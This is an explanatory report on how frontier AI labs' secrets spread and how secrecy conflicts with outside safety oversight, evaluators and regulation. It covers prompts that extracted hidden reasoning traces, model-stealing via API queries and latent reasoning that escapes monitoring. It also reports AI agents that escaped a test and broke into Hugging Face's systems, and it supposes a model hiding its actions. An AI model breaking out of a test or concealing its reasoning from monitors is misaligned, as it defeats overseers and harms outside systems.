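None of this research estimates the harm of losing a secret to a hostile state. When a researcher moves, the old lab's secret may reach a second company, which must then protect it too. If each lab has a 5 percent chance per year of losing a given secret to a foreign spy, and five labs know it, the chance that at least one loses it in a year is about 23 percent. A government concerned mainly with foreign theft might therefore accept much movement between American labs if they were all well protected, and would worry most about researchers joining the lab with the weakest security.

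## How much do public papers and released models reveal?

A rival can learn a good deal about how a lab builds its models without stealing anything or hiring the lab's staff. It can read the lab's papers, see what the lab's products can do, study how a released model behaves, or arrive at the same ideas independently. Isolated networks do little to prevent this, because the lab releases papers and products on purpose and independent discovery happens outside the lab.

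Suppose again that one lab had kept gradient clipping secret. A paper would give rivals the whole method. A released model would reveal less, since its answers would contain almost no information about how it was trained. But if the model was so large that everyone else's attempts at that size had failed, competitors would know that the failures could be prevented, and would put more people on finding out how. A good engineer at another lab might also think of clipping without that hint.

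### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. In its announcement, OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's graphs showed scores on a mathematics competition rising steadily as the company used more computing power for this training, and also as the model got more time to think about each question. OpenAI also included a handful of complete chains of thought, in which the model tries something, finds that it isn't working and goes back.

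OpenAI did not release the algorithm, the practice problems or the scoring method. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the company gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full version.

The graphs were probably the most useful part for a competitor. Before September 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that using large amounts of computing power for this kind of training would be worthwhile. Afterwards, a lab that had been dividing its chips among five promising ideas could devote most of them to this one.

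Competitors could still try the wrong methods. OpenAI published research in 2023 on scoring each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and many outsiders guessed that its o1 model relied on that or on a search through many possible continuations. DeepSeek tried both and later reported that neither had worked well.

### What DeepSeek published four months later

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after o1's preview. The finished model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, with weights anyone could download. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training in enough detail for other labs to try the method.

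DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and simple rules checked whether each one was correct and in the right format. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. This stage of training used no worked examples, yet R1-Zero's score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 percent. DeepSeek had published this training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI saw o1, so it already had an important part of the method.

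R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 with four steps:

1. It trained the base model on thousands of readable worked examples.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, now also rewarding the model for keeping to one language.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, added material on other subjects, and trained on the resulting set of about 800,000 samples.
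4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, in which other models judged how helpful and harmless the answers were.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, the order of training matters. Another model's judgment is less reliable than checking a sum, so DeepSeek could safely add it only once the reasoning was solid. A competitor with only OpenAI's graphs would have had to discover this by experiment.

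DeepSeek did not release R1's training code or data. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild the missing parts. That same week, a small group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30 of computing. This fell far short of building R1, but it let anyone check cheaply that the method worked.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5 model at almost the same time as DeepSeek. Both companies had seen o1, so their discoveries weren't entirely independent. They also faced the same problem as other labs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, and that a shortage of good training text was a likely cause. When every lab faces the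 same problem, several are likely to try the same solution.

### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw accounts they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Neither company published the evidence.

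DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it conceded that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

The details of the method give DeepSeek some support. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so an ordinary customer could have collected only answers and summaries, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning needed neither. Other groups also reproduced the technique without OpenAI's help. The method can work without distillation, but DeepSeek may still have used it. The thousands of worked examples in the first step, or part of the 800,000 samples in the third, could have come from another company's model, and outsiders can't check because DeepSeek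 never released them. Many of the replications also started from Alibaba's open models, which may have been trained on chatbot answers from the web too.

The public record shows that DeepSeek had a working method and that its base model was trained on some output from OpenAI's models. How much deliberate copying contributed to R1 is still disputed.

### How Astra's design became public

OpenAI's next notable design secret came out through a news report. On 1 September 2026, days before the company released its Astra model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed that Astra used an unusual internal design. The report relied on one anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*.

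The technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes text through a stack of layers once before it produces the next word, while a looped one repeats some of those layers several times. If ten layers each run four times, the model does forty layers' worth of work but stores the weights of only ten. It can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which is why the report alarmed safety researchers.

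The company's reply revealed a little more. To show that Astra still did most of its reasoning in readable text, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how much it used the looped design. A competitor could infer that OpenAI uses looping, but not very much. Even so, a week later *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

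The idea was already public. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues described a looped language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), 19 months before the Astra report, and released the model, code and data with the paper. Their model had 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). With enough loops, it used as much computing on each word as a model with 50 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests improved, sometimes dramatically.

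Rivals lacked a reason to think that looping was worth the trouble in a model of Astra's size. The published work also describes serious drawbacks. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each extra loop makes the user wait longer and, in the standard set-up, adds to the memory the model needs for the conversation so far, so that four loops take four times the memory of one. OpenAI had presumably found a way to live with these drawbacks. Neither The Information's report nor Pachocki's reply explained how, so rivals learned which public idea to take seriously but still had to do the engineering.

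Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further than OpenAI had. If they do, the leak will have spread the method without revealing any code.

An isolated network would not have prevented the leak, because the secret was the two-word name of a technique, and anyone who knew it could say it over the phone. Sharing it with fewer people might have helped, but everyone who trained the model or prepared it for release probably had to know it.

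### The secret that academics found again

Even a secret that nobody leaks can reach the public, as Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered in the 1970s. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 GCHQ's James Ellis showed that, in principle, they didn't need to. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep secret a different one for unlocking them. Ellis couldn't find the mathematics to make this work. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found it in 1973, by his own account in about half an hour. His method relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

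GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the same mathematics was protecting purchases on the internet, because academics in the United States had also worked it out, as far as anyone knows without help from inside GCHQ.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found again and published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for locking and unlocking | Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
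| A working system based on large primes | Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
| A way for strangers to agree on a key in public | Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking codes | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The time gained by keeping a discovery secret is valuable only if the owner uses it. GCHQ's security worked about as well as anyone could ask and gave it a lead of two to six years, but the agency made little use of that time because its computers were too slow for the calculations. IBM did better with differential cryptanalysis, which it kept secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. It had used its knowledge of the technique to strengthen a cipher that banks and governments then relied on for years.

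These four cases may make secrecy look weaker than it is, because the table can't include secrets that were never rediscovered or released.

AI secrets probably don't last as long as GCHQ's did, because far more people are looking. Very few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. If each outside group has a 5 percent chance of finding a given idea in any month, the secret lasts about ten months on average with two groups searching and less than two months with twenty. These figures are illustrative, and a big conceptual leap would take longer. But a product like o1 shortens the time, because groups that were working on something else join the search.

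### How far behind are the openly released models?

Outsiders can roughly measure how fast capability spreads by testing models with public weights, known as open models, against the best closed ones. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had matched the best closed ones' scores after 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Its October 2025 estimate, based on an index that combines many tests, was an average lag of about three months. In January 2026, it used the index to estimate that Chinese models, most of which are open, had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. All three estimates predate the strongest models of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

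*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses a similar trend to argue that no country can keep a lead in AI for long. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure compares countries, not open and closed models, and it measures a difference in test scores, where two points may represent a few weeks of work or a year.

A developer could know all of a leader's secrets and still trail it because it has less computing power, so the lag is not a reliable measure of how badly the leading labs leak. On the estimates given earlier, better methods and more computing power together raise the leaders' effective compute about fifteenfold a year. A developer with identical methods and a fifth of the computing power would therefore be about seven months behind the leader, the same as Epoch AI's average for Chinese models.

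The opposite error is also possible, because a follower can keep up without learning any of the leader's secrets if it invents good methods of its own or distils the leader's products.

Release dates can also make the lag between closed and open models look shorter than it is. If a closed lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August, the lag appears to be four months but is actually seven. Labs delay releases for reasons such as safety testing, and they sometimes keep their strongest models for internal use.

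The trend in open models' lag is better evidence about the effect of secrecy than the size of the lag. American labs began publishing much less in about 2023. If secrecy were the main thing holding followers back, open models should have fallen further behind after that, but the later of Epoch AI's two estimates shows a shorter lag. The two estimates used different methods, though, and the lag might have shrunk even faster if the labs had kept publishing.

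### What a model's answers reveal about its design

Researchers have also learned facts about closed models by using them as customers do. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models, up to some mathematical symmetries, for less than $20. They also found the exact width of the larger model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

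A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. From the list, it computes a score for every word it might write next. If the list holds 2,048 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, even though there are tens of thousands of words. Someone who collects enough scores can find the width by counting those ways.

Companies responded by showing customers fewer of the scores. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that was enough, using only the score of the word the model wrote and the time it took to respond. They tried the method on 32 open models, whose real designs they could look up. Their estimates of the width were off by 23 percent on average. For the number of layers and the total size, the average error was about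 53 percent in all but the smallest models. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) infers minimum sizes for 21 closed models using only the text they produce. Larger models memorize more of famous books, so Nikolić asked the closed models to continue fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and compared their accuracy with that of open models of known size. By this method, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has at least 111 billion.

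The minimums can be far too low. When Nikolić tried the method on open models with a comparable design, the minimums ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. For one model with a trillion parameters, the method gave a minimum of 111 billion.

Nikolić also noticed that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had the same minimum size, 111 billion parameters, and suggested that OpenAI had stopped enlarging its models and was improving them through better methods and data. That would be a useful hint to a competitor deciding where to spend its money. But the test can only return the size of one of the open models in the comparison, so three models of different sizes could easily get the same minimum.

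None of these studies recovered a training method. Knowing a model's size and shape helps a competitor estimate a rival's costs, but it doesn't show how the rival made the model good.

### Hidden reasoning that passed from one model to another

A reasoning model's chain of thought is far more useful to a competitor than the model's size, because the competitor can train on it. It includes the false starts and corrections that a finished answer leaves out. This is partly why OpenAI still gives customers only summaries, and why others keep trying to get the full text.

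In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in an OpenAI service that can condense a long conversation into an encrypted item the customer can't read. Xint found that one model's hidden reasoning could travel inside such an item to a different OpenAI model, which would then repeat it in plain text. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, before Xint published, and paid Xint $6,000, according to Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. In August, other researchers had described a related weakness that also affected Anthropic and Google.

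Xint did not train a model on the reasoning traces it recovered, so it showed that the traces could get out but not how much a competitor would gain from them. OpenAI has since published some evidence on that. Its 20 November statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, describes how it tries to prevent copying. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports two of the company's results. Small models that OpenAI trained on exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security work than those it trained on summaries. In an internal test, 54 percent of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra succeeded, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

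Even a 0.2 percent failure rate may be enough for a determined copier. At that rate, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces, and DeepSeek's first training step for R1 used only thousands of examples. OpenAI would probably notice a million such requests and close the accounts, so detection matters as much as the failure rate.

Distillation campaigns do happen, if AI companies' own accounts are right. Mascellino cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic attributed seven of them to labs based in China, and a statement by OpenAI that it had broken up an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Both companies have a commercial interest in blaming copying for their rivals' success. A lab that distils a model gets some of its abilities but not the methods that produced them, so it still needs methods of its own to overtake the leader.

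### What companies no longer publish

Public papers reveal less than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition as one reason. According to the *Washington Post*, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff around the same time that the company would publish work only after turning it into products.

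Google DeepMind then tightened its rules further. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, drawing on interviews with current and former researchers, reported that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher interviewed could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google DeepMind said it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. It has not released the rules, so outsiders can't tell how many papers they affect.

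Six months is a sensible length for such a delay because, by the earlier calculation, methods become about 1.7 times as efficient in that time. Few methods go a year or two without improvement, so the company loses little by publishing after that.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score also fell, from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed some of the questions in between.

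The papers that labs still publish also omit details, as the R1 paper did. Authors have little reason to list settings that took them months to find, and companies have good reason to keep those settings secret. Like a lack of tacit knowledge, these omissions hold back weak labs more than strong ones.

American companies still publish some research. In 2025, researchers from Google and several universities published a looped design called Mixture-of-Recursions. Chinese companies have made up for much of what American companies no longer publish. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all release detailed reports with their models, partly because openness wins them users and recruits. If they stopped, as they might once they had a lead to protect, the number of methods made public would fall quickly.

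### What share of progress is still public?

Nobody has measured how much public papers and released models reveal, and nobody outside the labs could, since it would require a list of the labs' secrets. The best historical evidence is the study by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the explained progress up to 2023. Google's researchers published both, so a lab that read only public papers could have learned the methods behind most of that progress.

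It is less clear how much papers and released models have revealed since then, and the amount varies between the parts of the job. The entries below are judgements based on what companies have released.

| Part of the job | What is public | What is mostly private |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Transformers, looping, and networks that use only part of themselves for each word | The exact designs of the leading closed models |
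| Planning a large run | The Chinchilla rule and later corrections | Each lab's measurements from its own biggest runs |
| Reasoning training | DeepSeek's recipe and many variations on it | The practice problems, the scoring and the newest improvements |
| Training data | Large filtered collections of web text | Material that labs bought, commissioned or generated |
| Failed ideas | A few, such as DeepSeek's | Nearly all of them |

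Data may now be the biggest gap in what is public. Anson Ho suspects that much of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. If he is right, the public share has fallen a long way, because companies publish less about their data than about almost anything else.

If open models stay a fixed number of months behind, everything the leaders know eventually becomes public in some form, and only their most recent knowledge is private at any moment. Modern language-model research goes back about fourteen years. With a six-month lag, and assuming steady progress, about 4 percent of it would be private at any time. A close competitor already has the other 96 percent, so that 4 percent is what separates the leader from everyone else.

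Public sources therefore help most when a company is far behind. A company two years behind the frontier would gain little from stealing research it could download, but most of the papers that would help a rival three months behind have not been published yet.

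## What does secrecy cost in outside oversight and shared safety research?

Outsiders need to know about a lab's last few months of work to judge whether its newest model is safe, but that is also the work a close rival can't read about. A rule that keeps a training method from a competitor can also keep it from a regulator or an independent tester.

### The objection and the usual reply

Critics of secrecy say it gives companies a respectable reason to hold back bad news. Suppose a lab finds that its new model sometimes conceals what it is doing. Publishing that would embarrass the company and might delay the launch. If the lab calls the details a research secret, nobody outside can check whether it is protecting a method or its reputation. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An employee who isn't sure whether a paragraph is sensitive will usually cut it, because leaking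 a secret could get them fired, while leaving out something harmless almost certainly won't.

A company can guard its methods and still disclose its risks, test results and incidents, much as a food company can keep a recipe secret and still list the allergens. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has done something like this. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by former OpenAI researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, quotes his public statement that people's ability to monitor models through their written reasoning is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". He warned the public of a growing risk without revealing anything a rival could build.

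A regulator would then ask how far that ability had fallen and why. More specific questions are harder to answer without revealing a method. The entries below are judgements.

| What the company discloses | What an overseer learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent broke into an outside system | Which safeguards failed and who may have suffered | Almost nothing about training |
| A score on a test of hacking ability | Whether the model needs tighter controls | That this level of ability is achievable |
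| The computing power used in training | How fast the company is scaling up | Its costs and, combined with test scores, how efficient its methods are |
| Why the model's written reasoning has become less informative | Whether monitoring still works | Possibly the model's design |
| How training discourages the model from deceiving people | Whether the company's safety claims hold up | The method itself |

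Companies therefore have little excuse for not disclosing incidents. The last two rows are harder, because the evidence for a safety claim may be the secret itself. One example is Astra's looped design, which interested both competitors and safety researchers. An older example is RLHF, which safety researchers helped develop to make models do what people want, and which became one of the most commercially important methods in the field.

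### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators, who test models and check safety claims, work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

Both companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the ideas discussed included having lab employees watch the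 evaluators work, and barring anyone placed at one lab from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew of past dealings with the labs, told Reuters that information about risk can overlap with intellectual property, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the story and includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its work. It said its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it can check and approve a new evaluator's reports until that firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose that the cuts were extensive.

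The companies acknowledge that they sometimes decide what counts as a secret. Letting evaluators disclose large cuts helps only a little, because deleting one sentence could remove a report's most important finding.

Much remains unknown, as the sources are anonymous and the talks were moving quickly. Both labs still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, stating that labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be a much stronger right than either company described. The reporting doesn't establish that any company has used a claim of secrecy to remove an unwelcome finding.

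Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

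On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give assessors access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people. News reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and wrote the letter that quotes Pachocki. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had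 asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it said they had violated "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it does not dismiss employees for that (AFP, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026).

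The researchers describe three separate situations. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it to the executive within minutes.

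Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept his managers informed and took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. They deny being the source of The Information's report on Astra.

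The published accounts don't establish what information the three researchers shared or which rule, if any, each broke. By 9 October OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons, and Forlini reports that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), an earlier report in The Straits Times, said the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026) cites a BBC report that some of the information was an external organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets in question, and the researchers are defending their reputations.

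Parts of both accounts could be true. A company can clearly forbid sharing confidential information but have no clear rule about what the person assigned to help an auditor may tell that auditor. If Wang's account is right, her case began with an ordinary failure of access control, in which a permission stayed in place after it was no longer needed.

Whoever is right, other researchers who can't tell what they are allowed to share will probably say less to outside testers. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. That would take very little effort and would also help the company's security, since people are more likely to follow a rule they have read.

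### Safety research between competitors

Companies can do some safety research together without sharing secrets. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, and neither had to explain how it trained its models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two also came close to a deal on stress-testing.

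An agreement about how to design models is much harder to verify. Suppose five companies promise to limit how much reasoning their models do without writing it down. To check this, someone has to find out whether each model loops and how many times, details OpenAI tried to keep private for Astra. A company could also break the promise and cite secrecy when the others asked questions.

Leaks don't necessarily solve this. Korbak and colleagues say the report on Astra undermined their work on limits between companies. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that competitors learned the technique was worth trying before anyone had agreed to limit it.

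### Arguments for and against restricting research knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how to protect an insight but take no position on which insights should be secret. Writers who do take a position disagree, partly because they fear different things.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, calls for governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. A halt would rely largely on controlling specialised chips, and better training methods would slowly undermine it. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, too few for inspectors to find easily. The agenda therefore calls for stronger security for algorithmic secrets and considers limits on publishing them.

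Labs can protect research secrets without hiding everything from governments. Barnett and Scher also ask how much of private AI development governments should be able to see. In one of their scenarios, countries hold back because each can see and sabotage the others' projects, so a perfectly sealed lab would make the scenario less stable. Security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch each other.

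Caputo is more cautious about regulating ideas and would limit such regulation to narrow dangers. When progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could focus on the few companies that could afford the chips. People can work on ideas without buying those chips, so rules about ideas could also affect academics and small firms. Caputo prefers more transparency, with governments monitoring algorithmic innovation as well as data and computing power, and wants to protect civil liberties.

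Knowledge is hard to restrict even when the danger is narrow, as with nuclear weapons. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Most AI methods would be even harder to restrict because they have so many harmless uses. Gradient clipping, for example, helps to train models that read X-rays as well as dangerous models.

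In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what a developer shares. Sharing safety techniques and goals seemed beneficial to him. Sharing code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities would probably do good at first by spreading the benefits of AI, but it could also make the race closer as very advanced AI approached. The winner might then be whoever skipped every precaution that took time. This argument supports guarding methods while disclosing risks, although a safety technique can also speed up the race, as RLHF did.

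Computer scientists have long objected to "security by obscurity", the belief that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this objection to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and keeps out the people who would have found the flaws.

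The comparison works well for safeguards. If a lab's system for detecting misbehaving agents fails as soon as someone describes it, the system was already weak, and outside critics might have said so earlier. The comparison works less well for training methods. Kerckhoffs wanted the cipher to stay secure after publication, so that only the key had to be secret. A training recipe is more like the key, since a competitor who reads it has what the lab was trying to protect. Labs therefore have a better case for hiding how they make a model capable than how they keep it under control.

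AI models learn from published text, which creates a complication Kerckhoffs didn't face. A detailed description of a monitoring system could end up in the training data of the next model the system has to monitor. That is a reason to withhold some details from the public, but not from a qualified evaluator.

### Evaluators on company premises

An evaluator based at the lab can read internal documents, question staff and run tests without taking files away. Anthropic hopes this will let evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does.

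The labs' fear of leaks is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. In the earlier illustration, a lab has 1,000 staff in 20 compartments, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year. Ten evaluators who can see every compartment add about a 1 percent yearly chance that someone leaks the whole recipe. That is much lower than the 63 percent for a lab with no compartments, but it is a new risk for a lab where nobody else sees everything. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would make them less likely to carry secrets between labs by accident, but it would also deprive the public of people who can compare the labs.

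Outsiders would still see only the evaluators' conclusions and whatever evidence they can publish. The lab may also steer evaluators away from a problem or not know about it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the independence of the AI evaluation field and the state of its science, so even complete access wouldn't guarantee a correct answer.

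Funding is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. To settle disputes over redactions, the two sides could follow the courts, where a judge reads a disputed document in private and decides what to release. If they used a referee whom neither side could dismiss, the company could no longer decide alone what to redact.

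### Disclosure to government alone

A company could give regulators information that it withholds from everyone else. The EU's AI Act already works partly like this. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities and provide technical documentation on request, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

Voters and customers would still not know what the government had learned, or whether it had acted. A government may be slow to announce that a company's models are dangerous if it wants its country to lead in AI, or if it buys those models for its own military. Independent scientists couldn't check the officials' reasoning either.

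Collecting several labs' secrets in one office would also create an attractive target for spies. Inspectors could avoid that by reading the most sensitive documents at the lab and taking away only their findings.

### Protected whistleblowing

A 2016 US federal law protects whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to nonprofit evaluators, and much of what worries safety researchers isn't illegal. Some newer state law also protects certain warnings about catastrophic danger.

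Whistleblowing can reveal problems that a company would not disclose voluntarily, but only if someone inside recognises the problem and is willing to risk their career to report it. Restricting what each team knows makes this less likely. If one team knows that a model behaves oddly in tests and another knows that the company has given it more freedom, neither may see the danger. Officials may also struggle to judge a warning from someone who knows only some of the facts.

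### Delayed publication

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish after a delay that allows time for a fix. Hall and colleagues describe this as coordinated disclosure. AI companies could handle incidents similarly, telling the affected organisations at once and the public a little later. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents on their systems, according to Information Age.

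A lab could wait longer to publish its training methods. By the earlier arithmetic, a year-old method is no use to a rival at most a year behind, unless it includes a trick the rival never found. The lab could therefore publish much of its safety evidence after 12 months, including the parts that describe its methods, and lose little. Employees who knew the evidence would be published might also be more careful about what they told the public in the meantime.

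The delay would hide the evidence about the models people were using at the time. Labs now replace models so often that a report published a year late would usually describe one that most customers had stopped using. Outsiders could learn from it whether the company had been honest, but too late to object to the release.
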